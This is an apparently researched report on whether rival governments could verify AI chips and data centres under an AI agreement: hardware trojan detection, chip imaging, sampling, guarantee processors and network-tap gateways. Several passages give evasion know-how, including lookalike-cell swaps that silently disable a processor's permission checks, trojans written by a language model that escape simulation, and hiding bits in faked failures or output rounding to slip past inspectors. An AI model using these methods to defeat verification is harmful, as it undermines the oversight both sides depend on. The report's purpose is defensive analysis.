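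Inspectors can also try to set a trojan off. In *FuCE*, Debnath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) combine two ways of generating tests. The first randomly changes inputs and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the design, and the second calculates which input would satisfy a particular condition. To show why both are needed, they wrote a short example with a trojan that waits about a million cycles. An earlier tool of the first kind never got past the opening condition, and one of the second kind ran out of memory. Debnath and colleagues warn defenders never to assume they know where a trojan will be. Their method compares the design's output with that of a model known to be correct, and an inspector who distrusts the designer may not have such a model.

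### Detectors that learn from examples

Researchers train machine-learning detectors on circuits whose trojan gates are already marked. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes each gate by 36 features. Thirteen concern the gate's position in the circuit, such as its distance from the nearest memory cell, 16 record its type, and seven measure how its signals behave in simulation. The detector learns which combinations of features are associated with trojans.

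Many such studies use Trust-Hub, a public collection that contains several trojans for each of a few circuits. Xiao and colleagues showed that detectors can score much higher when versions of the same circuit appear in both the training and the test data. They measured performance with F1, which is 1 only if the detector finds every trojan gate and raises no false alarms. One common method, a random forest, scored 0.91 with this overlap and 0.46 when they kept every version of the test circuit out of the training data. A second method fell from 0.95 to 0.46. These figures are rough because there were only five families of circuits, but anybody inspecting a new AI chip would also be using a detector that had not been trained on versions of its circuit.

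In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) made a related criticism of trojan tests on manufactured chips. They argued that the high published detection rates depended on the trojans being placed at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the location carefully.

Large designs cause further problems for detectors. In November 2025 Popryho and colleagues reported how three leading detectors trained on Trust-Hub performed on seven designs of up to 1.78 million nodes.

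- HW2VEC did no better than chance on the rarest signals once designs reached about 200,000 nodes, and it couldn't process the four largest at all.
- Netwise processed every design but became less sensitive on the four largest.
- NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49% to 70%. It highlighted logic near the trigger without identifying the trigger itself.

Members of the same group had developed Netwise and NetVGE, which makes it less likely that the test was unfair to them.

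The group's newest detector handles larger designs. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, rewrite the whole netlist as two-input AND gates and inversions. Their program learns which connections are normal in that design and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. It needs no marked examples or clean reference. It ran on designs of up to 9.87 million nodes and, according to the paper, clearly separated trojan nodes from the rest. This approach may suit AI chips, because they repeat the same arithmetic unit thousands of times and an irregular copy should stand out.

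The method assumes that an attacker can't make a trojan look like ordinary logic. Popryho and colleagues accept that such a disguise is possible in theory but consider it impractical in a dense chip. They also exclude analogue trojans. They say modern netlists contain hundreds of millions to several billion gates. Their largest test was about a hundredth the size of a billion-node AI chip.

### What the false alarms would cost

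Farahmandi and colleagues report that FANCI wrongly flags 1% to 8% of a circuit's nodes and flags some even in clean circuits. The 8% comes from a circuit with 311 gates. On each of their four largest circuits, the share is almost exactly 1%, which looks more like a rounded rate applied to each circuit than four separate counts. The table applies these rates, along with the random forest's average rate on unfamiliar circuits, to a billion nodes. Its estimates are based on an engineer spending one minute on each flagged node and working 2,000 hours a year.

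| Detector | Harmless nodes flagged | Nodes to review | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FANCI, lower rate | 1% | 10 million | 83 person-years |
| FANCI, higher rate | 8% | 80 million | 667 person-years |
| Random forest | 0.31% | 3.1 million | 26 person-years |

The contest gives a similar figure. Reviewers spent about an hour on each design, so if a typical design had 10,000 gates, reviewing a billion gates would take about 100,000 hours, or 50 person-years.

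A government could afford this review for an important chip. At $200,000 a year each, 83 engineers would cost about $17 million, a small fraction of the cost of designing an advanced chip. Software could also confirm that repeated blocks are identical, so engineers would need to review only one copy of each.

The greater problem is that the reviewers might still miss the trojan. On unfamiliar circuits, the random forest found only 39% of the trojan gates. If a trojan had 300 gates, reviewers would see about 117 of them among 3.1 million harmless ones, or one in 26,000. They would need to recognise only one, but a minute is not long to spot a gate that somebody has tried to disguise. Ranking the nodes doesn't always help either. In one circuit, none of the 16 trojan gates was among the 20 nodes FANCI ranked most suspicious.

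AI reviewers could make the work much cheaper. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) presents a system in which several language-model agents look for vulnerabilities in hardware designs. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) cites similar systems, including TrojanLoC, which searches a design's code for trojans. If an agent could examine a node for ten cents, examining ten million nodes would cost $1 million. The agent could also check a suspicious circuit against the specification for a legitimate purpose, which FANCI doesn't do.

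AI also helps attackers. In *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), large-scale random simulation failed to detect trojans written by a language model. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI reviewers on a complete AI chip containing trojans designed to fool them. Until somebody does, a clean report from an AI reviewer is useful evidence but far weaker than a proof.

### Who gets to see the design

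An inspector needs the netlist and usually the RTL, the cell library, and a specification detailed enough to check the design against. These files are among the most valuable secrets of a company like Huawei or Nvidia. A rival could use them to copy the chip, and an intelligence agency could search them for weaknesses to exploit.

The owner could let inspectors work in a guarded room, on computers that never leave it. Huawei accepted a similar arrangement when security-cleared staff in England examined its source code. The inspectors would bring their own checking software and take away only the result and a digital fingerprint of the files, which would let them check later whether anyone had changed the files. The inspectors' software might still copy parts of the design into its report, and the owner's computers might alter the result, so both sides would want to read the software and agree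 beforehand exactly what leaves the room.

The closed-box method could also let the owner reveal less. To prove that nothing outside the limiter can lower the count, inspectors need to read only the limiter, perhaps 10,000 gates out of a billion. To check that the counter misses no work, they would also need to see its connections to the arithmetic units and confirm that the chip has no other arithmetic units. That is much harder to do without revealing the chip's overall structure.

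A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, an owner could eventually use one to show that a secret netlist satisfies the limiter's properties. Researchers have built such proofs for the kind of logical formula that property checkers solve, but a proof about a whole AI chip would be far larger.

### Checks that both sides could accept

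China won't want to rely on a checker from Synopsys, and the United States won't want to rely on one from a Chinese vendor such as X-Epic. They could run both checkers on the same design files. A government that had sabotaged its own country's checker would then also have to get its hidden circuit past the other country's checker.

Two checkers can still make the same mistake if they receive the same false information. Saravanan and colleagues, for example, got a faulty processor past Cadence's checker by giving it an altered cell library. The two sides would therefore first have to check the library against the foundry's own circuit drawings.

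They would also have to agree on what the files mean. Xiao and colleagues excluded one Trust-Hub circuit because duplicated names in its file made it unclear how the gates were connected. Two honest checkers might read such a file differently, and the foundry's software might read it a third way. Inspectors should reject any file that can be read in more than one way.

If the checkers disagree, a reported failure is easier to confirm than a reported pass. A checker that finds a fault also produces the input that triggers it, so anyone can simulate the design with that input and see the count fall. A pass normally comes with no such evidence, so the other side has to trust the software.

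Proof certificates solve much of this problem. Some solvers can produce a certificate that records every step of their proof that one of these logical formulas has no solution. Each step follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, so a short, separate program can check the whole certificate. Unlike the big design tools, this checker can be small enough for engineers from both countries to read in full or write themselves. They would also need a trusted program to translate the netlist and the property into a formula, but that translation is much simpler than the solver's search for a solution.

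Certificates can be enormous. One for a well-known mathematical problem solved by computer in 2016 took up 200 terabytes. A limiter with a few thousand gates should need a far smaller certificate, especially if its designers keep it simple to make the proof easier.

In proof-carrying hardware, which Knechtel and colleagues list among the defences against trojans, the designer must supply the proof. A Chinese company would deliver its limiter with a proof of the agreed properties, and the inspectors would only have to check the proof. The company could use any tool to find it, including an American program it distrusts or an AI system that nobody fully understands, because a false proof would fail the check.

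## Can a finished chip be shown to match the checked design?

Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its layout by photographing its transistors under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip and can miss a few well-chosen changes. The main published tests cover chips from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a whole AI processor, which foundries make at 7 nanometres or below.

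A digital fingerprint can show that the foundry received the same layout file that inspectors checked, but somebody could still change the design when the foundry turns that file into masks, the stencils through which it prints each layer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who intercept the file, break into the foundry's storage or work at the foundry. One employee with access to the files could be enough, because normal production would carry the altered design through to the finished chip.

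Designers fill gaps in the layout with cells that do nothing, and the attacker could replace these with a trojan. The attacker could also swap a working cell for another from the same library. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* that nobody has reported a hardware trojan in the wild.

### Comparing photographs with the layout

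The transistors lie underneath all the wiring, so inspectors reach them from the back of the chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, used this procedure:

1. A milling machine removes most of the silicon from the back, and a chemical, choline hydroxide, dissolves more of it to expose the lowest layer.
2. A scanning electron microscope takes several thousand overlapping pictures, which software stitches together.
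3. The software mirrors and stretches the combined picture until it lines up with the layout file.
4. It cuts out the picture of each cell and labels it with the type of cell that the layout puts there.
5. Where the layout has a filler cell, the software looks for vias, the vertical connections that working cells need. Where the layout has a working cell, it compares the picture with a reference picture of that type.
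6. People examine the mismatches.

This identifies the cells but not the wiring above them, so it would miss an attack that only rerouted wires. To catch one, inspectors would also have to remove and photograph the wiring layer by layer. Sisejkovic and colleagues say such complete reverse engineering can take several months for one chip.

### What the test on real chips found

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed four chips during his PhD and had them manufactured. He couldn't add trojans to the finished chips, so he altered their layout files instead. Compared with the altered files, each chip looked as if four fillers and six working cells had been replaced with other working cells. His colleagues then searched for the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells without knowing where they were.

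| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Six cells are too few for a reliable miss rate for that generation. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. At 28 nanometres a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, and working in a clean room would help.

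The false-alarm rate is low. At the 28-nanometre rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms, which engineers could review in about two person-years at a minute each. Comparing a chip with its design produces far fewer false alarms than searching the netlist for suspicious logic would, because the inspectors know what every cell should look like.

But Moos placed his changes at random, and a real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see.

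### Cells that look alike but behave differently

Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to test how well such an attacker could do. They combined 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise and recorded where its vias were. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. A pair's score is the share of vias that match, so a pair with 12 of 16 matching scores 0.75.

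In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs scored 1. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. In most of the lookalike pairs, the two cells have opposite outputs. At 28 nanometres, for example, some inverters, which turn a one into a zero, have the same via patterns as buffers, which pass the signal on unchanged.

The researchers then built a trojan from such pairs in the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. They swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre one. The circuit that checks programs' permissions then allowed every operation, so any program could read protected secrets. The swaps needed no new wiring because the replacement cells had their connections in the same places.

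They didn't manufacture the altered processors, but the earlier study had already photographed nearly all the cell types involved. Their trojan also has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that waited for a secret signal would need many more swaps.

Dorschel and colleagues also improved the inspection method. Their software found all 24 replaced cells in the original test, including the three that the first team had missed. It raised 91 false alarms at 28 nanometres but more than 5,000 at 65, where it misclassified bright specks as vias. Better software can therefore fix ordinary misses, but it can't use vias to distinguish two cells whose vias are identical.

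Designers can fix that problem by telling their tools not to use the lookalike cells. For the 28-nanometre processor, this meant excluding nine cell types, which increased the area by only 0.013% and power use by only 0.022%. The attacker could still take those cells from the foundry's library, but they would no longer closely resemble anything in the design. This is well worth doing for any chip that somebody may later inspect.

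Checking the shapes on a chip doesn't help against a foundry that changes the doping of a few transistors (the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts), because the shapes stay the same. Some microscope methods can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

### AI chips at 7 nanometres and below

Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike in newer generations, because denser layouts are more regular. The evidence for this is limited to one library, at 28 nanometres, where the average similarity score was 0.50, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations.

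Electron microscopes can resolve the features of newer chips. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9000S and identified SMIC's 7-nanometre process. But a search for trojans has to cover the whole chip, not just the small areas needed to identify a process.

Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, photographing an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would take one microscope about 3.4 years, or 50 microscopes 25 days. Chips with smaller features need finer images, and halving the pixel width would quadruple the time. Faster microscopes designed for chips would reduce the time. A government could probably inspect one AI chip this way, but not hundreds.

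X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle inspectors could examine it without destroying it. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes images with a resolution of 4 nanometres, sharp enough to study individual transistors in a commercial 7-nanometre chip. But the researchers first cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. An 800-square-millimetre chip could be divided into about 40 million such samples. The work also needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

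The same institute has imaged part of a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a sample, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. That resolution would barely separate the finest wires of a 7-nanometre chip, which are about 20 nanometres wide. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) says these methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection.

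Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, used a smaller instrument that doesn't need a synchrotron. They imaged part of a chip made with a 130-nanometre process, which is about two decades old. Even this method altered the chip, because they had to add a layer of platinum to it to generate the X-rays.

### How many chips inspectors would have to destroy

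Inspection clears only the chips that inspectors examine, and they can't use those chips afterwards. For the rest of the batch they have to rely on sampling. If a share f of a large batch is altered and inspectors destroy n randomly chosen chips, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors destroy 300 to examine them, the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. They therefore have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

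| Share of chips altered | Chance of success with 300 chips | Chips needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 29,956 |

Inspectors must destroy about ten times as many chips each time the share of altered chips falls to a tenth of its previous level. The arithmetic differs slightly for a small batch, but the problem remains. If a batch of 10,000 contains one altered chip, inspectors must destroy 9,500 for a 95% chance of finding it. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, likewise conclude that destructive testing works only when an attacker has altered a large share of the chips.

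At $30,000 a chip, destroying 300 would cost $9 million, and destroying 2,995 would cost about $90 million. Microscope time is a bigger obstacle. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about 1,000 years to image 300 large AI chips.

These figures assume that inspectors never miss an altered chip. If they missed half of the altered chips at random, they would need to inspect 598 chips instead of 299 for the same 95% confidence. But if they can't see a lookalike cell swap on the first chip, they won't see it on the others either, so a larger sample doesn't help.

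An altered share as small as 1% is less likely than it may seem, because a foundry prints every copy of a design through the same masks. A changed mask alters every chip made with it, so inspectors would need to destroy only one. To alter a small share, the foundry would need a second version of at least one mask, and it would most naturally use that mask on whole wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes about 60 large AI chips at a time. If inspectors know which wafer each chip came from, they can destroy one chip from each wafer, or about 170 out of 10,000. But a dishonest foundry could lie about which chips came from which wafer, or switch masks halfway through a wafer.

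Inspectors could save far more time by photographing only the part of the chip that matters most. If they have already proved that nothing outside a usage limiter can lower its count, they then need to confirm that the limiter on the chip matches the one in the file. A limiter with 10,000 gates would cover roughly a thousandth of a square millimetre at 7 nanometres, and photographing its cells might take minutes. Inspectors would also have to photograph its wiring and follow the stop signal to the circuits it controls, since a trojan could cut that signal elsewhere. Even so, they might manage to check a sample of 300 chips.

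Inspectors can test the chips they don't destroy by measuring power use, signal delays or radiation and comparing the results with those of a chip known to be clean. This is cheap and doesn't damage the chips, but Sisejkovic and colleagues point out that ordinary manufacturing differences between chips hide small trojans.

### Designs that protect themselves from the factory

Wu and colleagues' method, TPAD, adds circuits that check the chip's output while it runs. One circuit calculates whether a secret selection of output bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and another predicts the answer from the inputs. If the two disagree, something has changed the output. The owner loads the secret selection after manufacture, so the foundry doesn't know which bits will be checked.

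One such random check catches a wrong output half the time, so three checks catch 87.5% of wrong outputs and eight catch 99.6%. Wu and colleagues report the same range for general processors when the attacker doesn't know the design in detail. TPAD raises no false alarms, but it misses trojans that leak secrets by radio or through power use without changing any output.

On a general processor, TPAD adds 114% to 165% to the area and 34% to 61% to the power use, which would rule it out for most commercial chips. The overhead is much smaller for specialised circuits. Wu and colleagues tested a data compressor and a circuit for Fourier transforms, and the increase in area was as low as 7.4%. TPAD might also add little to an AI chip, which consists largely of repeated arithmetic units, but they didn't test one.

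*SCARF* (Eslami, Ghasempouri and Pagliarini, 2024) has lower overhead but offers weaker protection. It turns rules that engineers wrote to verify a design into permanent checking circuits. It then fills gaps in the layout with copies of existing gates and compares the copies' outputs with the originals'. The copies also leave an attacker less room to add circuits. On five blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, they increased area and power by less than 20%, and by less than 10% on all but the smallest block.

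The protection was patchy. In four of the blocks, only between 11% and 37% of the circuit had a path to a checker, and a path doesn't guarantee that the checker will notice a trojan. Between 27% and 36% of each layout was still empty. The method is also meant to stop only added logic, not swapped cells.

Filling gaps is practical in manufactured chips. In *SALSy*, Eslami, Perez and Pagliarini (2023) made a 65-nanometre chip with layout protections and measured a modest increase in power use. But *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nanometres in which 23 designers in four teams tried to secure layouts against three expert attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

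Split manufacturing withholds part of the design from each factory. One foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and another adds the rest, so the first can't easily tell what each gate does or where a trojan would be useful. The designer has to find two foundries with compatible processes that are willing to pass half-finished wafers between them. That is difficult for any generation of chip and probably unrealistic at 7 nanometres, where very few companies could carry out either stage.

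A Chinese designer that uses SMIC has little reason to adopt SCARF or split manufacturing, because both assume that the design tools can be trusted and the foundry cannot. This designer is more likely to distrust the tools than the foundry. TPAD suits it better because it also covers synthesis and layout tools, but checking the netlist with an independent equivalence checker gives much of the same protection without making the chip larger.

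SMIC could still have a bribed employee or a hacker in its network. The designer's best defenses against them are to sign the layout file, restrict and log access to it, and exclude lookalike cells, all of which cost very little. The stronger protections make more sense for a Chinese company that sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan.

Foreign inspectors who distrust SMIC can't rely on the designer to install these protections. If the designer and the foundry are working together, TPAD doesn't help the inspectors, because the designer knows the secret selection of bits and can give it to the foundry.

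## What can rivals verify if neither trusts the other's chips or tools?

Two rival governments could probably check how a known data centre uses its AI chips without trusting the chips, but only if the owner lets inspectors monitor everything that enters and leaves the building. They could instead try to make chips that both sides trust, so that inspectors need less access to the building, but the inspectors would then have to show that the chips contain no hidden circuits. Engineers began building prototypes of the necessary equipment in 2026, and none is ready for an agreement between states.

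### What each proposal asks states to trust

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers AI chips with built-in checking functions. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that these functions are present and intact. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems and direct inspection costs would be no worse than those that states accepted for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear bases were.

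The nuclear comparison is more convincing for access and cost than for electronics, because inspectors who count missiles don't have to trust a chip that the other side designed. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, reports that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

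*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that needs no special functions in the monitored chips. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors re-run a sample of them in a second data centre that both sides trust. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret training run. But both sides must be able to trust that the second data centre's chips give the inspectors correct results and don't leak the owner's models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

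*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually work without the others. Only one relies on functions inside the AI chip.

| Proposal or layer | What does the checking | Who has to trust it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions in the AI chip (Baker; layer 1) | The chip's circuits and firmware | Inspectors, who must trust the designer, tools and foundry or check their work |
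| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip | Both sides |
| Re-running jobs (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips in a second data centre | Both sides |
| Network taps (layer 2) | Devices that copy data from cables | Both sides, unless each contributes its own |
| Analogue sensors (layer 3) | Power meters and similar instruments, and computers that analyse the readings | Both sides, though the sensors are simple |
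| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence (layers 4 to 6) | People | Nobody has to trust a chip |

States could start using the last three layers soonest, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Only a few designers might know about a hidden circuit, while thousands of people might work on a large secret training project.

### Making the chip trustworthy

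*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It encrypts and signs the data that leaves the AI chip, and could enforce agreed rules. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. That circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely and use it as the kind of kill switch that Chinese officials suspected in the H20.

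Aarne and Petrie describe how states could use such a device even if they can't agree on one design. Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. China could design its processor with Chinese tools and the United States could use American ones, so a hidden circuit in one would have to avoid detection by the other. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trust around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

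Both processors would still depend on the same AI chip for information. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) stresses that the guarantee processor needs robust access to measurements from the AI chip. A hidden circuit in that chip could supply false measurements, and both processors would then sign the same false report. The circuit would have more trouble secretly exchanging data with other chips, because that data would have to pass through the guarantee processors.

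The factory is another weak point. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, did not cover factory inspection or the tracking of parts between factories. Aarne and Petrie later proposed several precautions. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the intended design unless an international official approved another. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen test sites, and customers would receive a random mix of processors, so an attacker who corrupted a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

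If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to 9.5%. Sampling therefore works better against a secret training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of an AI model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough.

Without a guarantee processor, rivals have to rely on the AI chip's own security features. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of "confidential computing", which lets several parties process shared data without revealing it to one another. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a hostile state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. If an AI chip's flaws were in its circuits, owners might have to replace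 the chips. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Verification is harder when the chip's designer is untrusted. Inspectors would have to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the designer to someone both sides accept. The designer might also understate the chip's speed, leaving spare capacity for secret work.

Baker and colleagues mention that inspectors could rerun the design software to check whether the RTL produces the layout they were given. For a chip made with Chinese tools, they would need the same tools and the foundry's PDK. Even then, the software might not produce the same layout twice, and running it on a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. An equivalence check is more practical because it doesn't require identical layouts.

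*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects chip design and manufacture well enough. It recommends combining several, with neutral third parties carrying out the checks and the most critical chips getting the strictest ones. A guarantee processor is a good candidate for the strictest checks because it is much simpler than an AI chip. It might also work if made with an older manufacturing process, which would make it easier to photograph, though encrypting an AI chip's data at full speed could require a newer one.

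### Putting devices around an untrusted chip

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway in which no processor has to satisfy both sides. It works roughly like this:

1. Every cable between the AI data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
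3. A processor supplied by the inspectors calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner stores the contents.
4. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data.
5. Guarded computers re-run the declared work on that data and check whether it gives the recorded output.

The owner doesn't have to trust the inspectors' processor. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the processor sends, and the owner recalculates the hashes to check that no other information is hidden in them. The owner's device then forwards the hashes at fixed times, and a second splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the device hasn't changed them. In its simplest form, a splitter is two optical fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

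The gateway also needs random numbers for the header fields. If one side chose them, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

Checking stored data is much cheaper than destroying chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks give the inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% of AI chips were altered, the inspectors would have to destroy about $90 million worth to have roughly the same chance of finding one.

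### What a hidden circuit could still do

The gateway limits how much data a hidden circuit can send out, though the circuit can still do secret calculations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. An owner who faked failures at that rate could hide about 13 bits in each by choosing where to break off an answer, or roughly 1,250 bits a day. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about five hours, and sending a one-terabyte AI model would take 18 million years.

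The AI's ordinary answers could leak much more. Small rounding differences can change an answer when it is re-run, so inspectors have to tolerate some variation. The owner could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). At 400 million tokens a second, the whole cluster could leak 40 megabits a second and send out the same model in under three days.

This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the owner controls all the answers. Software that gives exactly the same result each time would stop most of the leak, though it could slow down ordinary work. In April 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published such software for one of its models, and Cankaya and colleagues report that it supposedly causes little slowdown.

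The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so someone could send a hidden circuit its trigger inside an ordinary-looking question. Chips might also communicate by radio or through the power lines. Inspectors therefore have to search for other connections and continuously monitor the building, tasks the gateway's designers leave to others.

If inspectors re-run the work on the same model of AI chip as the owner's, both chips may contain the same hidden circuit. A question containing a trigger could then make both run the same forbidden calculation and give the same answer, so the re-run would match. Cankaya suggests withholding the owner's recorded answer from the inspectors' chip, which prevents the chip from copying it but doesn't help if the trigger is in the question.

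Baker and colleagues also suggest running the job on the inspectors' own type of chip, or imitating the owner's chip in software. One expert told them that imitation takes about 10,000 times as much computing as using the real chip. Checking only a sample of the answers could make this practical. Imitating 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take as much computing as producing 32 billion tokens normally, which the cluster in the example does in 80 seconds. The inspectors would need to know exactly how the chip rounds its results. Checking a section of a training run would take far more work.

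Training also generates heavy traffic inside the building that never reaches the gateway. Inspectors could tap this traffic too, but Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap between racks misses data that stays within a rack. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record samples or analyse the data immediately.

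### Cost, time and secrets

| | Make the chip trustworthy | Surround the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 5% extra, or 10% with two rival processors, in Aarne and Petrie's illustration; far more if owners must replace their AI chips | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally under 1% |
| Time | Under two years to design and test one version that fits existing chips, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate; longer for new AI chips | Cankaya's target is weeks or months to install |
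| Secrets exposed | The guarantee processor's design, and the AI chip's design if inspectors have to trust it | The data centre's location and layout; its data stays in the building, but the inspectors' computers process samples of it |
| What a hidden circuit in the AI chip could still do | Supply false measurements, or falsify the chip's own reports | Calculate in secret, leak small results, or deceive a re-run on the same type of chip |

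The costs and installation times are targets and estimates, since nobody has built either system at full scale. Cankaya's timetable looks optimistic, because a tap needs a complex signal processor to turn light into data, and Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply of such processors takes years, even for one country's own use. Cankaya proposes using several processors from different suppliers and comparing their results.

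Surrounding the chip with inspectors' equipment is still the better choice for two governments that distrust each other's industries. If inspectors misjudge an AI chip's design, every copy may be unreliable for years, but they can replace a faulty tap, and each side can build its own. The guarantee processor could later provide a second check, especially if owners don't want inspectors' equipment throughout their data centres.

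### The prototypes of 2026

In July 2026, people from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development in a controlled way. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes work on one such tool. Amodo is building a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and re-runs some of the chips' computations.

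Another company, Lucid Computing, is inviting attacks on its equipment. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with 16 Nvidia H100s. A government-funded institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. One aim is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the work of 10,000.

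Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The system relies partly on attestation by the servers' own processors, so it doesn't treat the chips as fully untrusted. Lucid also cites an Amodo assessment that rates the security of the re-running equipment, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track". The gateway is even less advanced. Its designers simulated it at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers, however, have built devices that clean packet headers at that higher speed.

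These projects use Nvidia chips. Testing the same methods on Huawei's accelerators would be more informative for an agreement with China, because those chips round numbers and connect to one another differently from Nvidia's.

### A data centre full of Chinese accelerators

Suppose American inspectors want to check a data centre in China that uses accelerators designed by a Chinese company with Chinese tools and manufactured by SMIC. They would need Chinese consent for nearly every useful step.

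| Step | Needed for | What China would have to allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the RTL, netlist and cell library | Trusting the chip | Disclosure by the designer and SMIC |
| Watch production and take random chips | Trusting the chip | Inspectors inside SMIC and the packaging plants |
| Share control of keys and firmware | Trusting the chip | The designer gives up sole authority |
| Install taps and search for other connections | Surrounding the chip | Repeated access to the building |
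| Store traffic and produce samples | Surrounding the chip | Years of cooperation by the owner |
| Re-run the work exactly | Surrounding the chip | Some of the accelerators, or a precise description of their arithmetic |
| Count all AI chips and the factories that make them | Both | Declarations and inspections across the country |
| Use satellites and spies | Both | Nothing |

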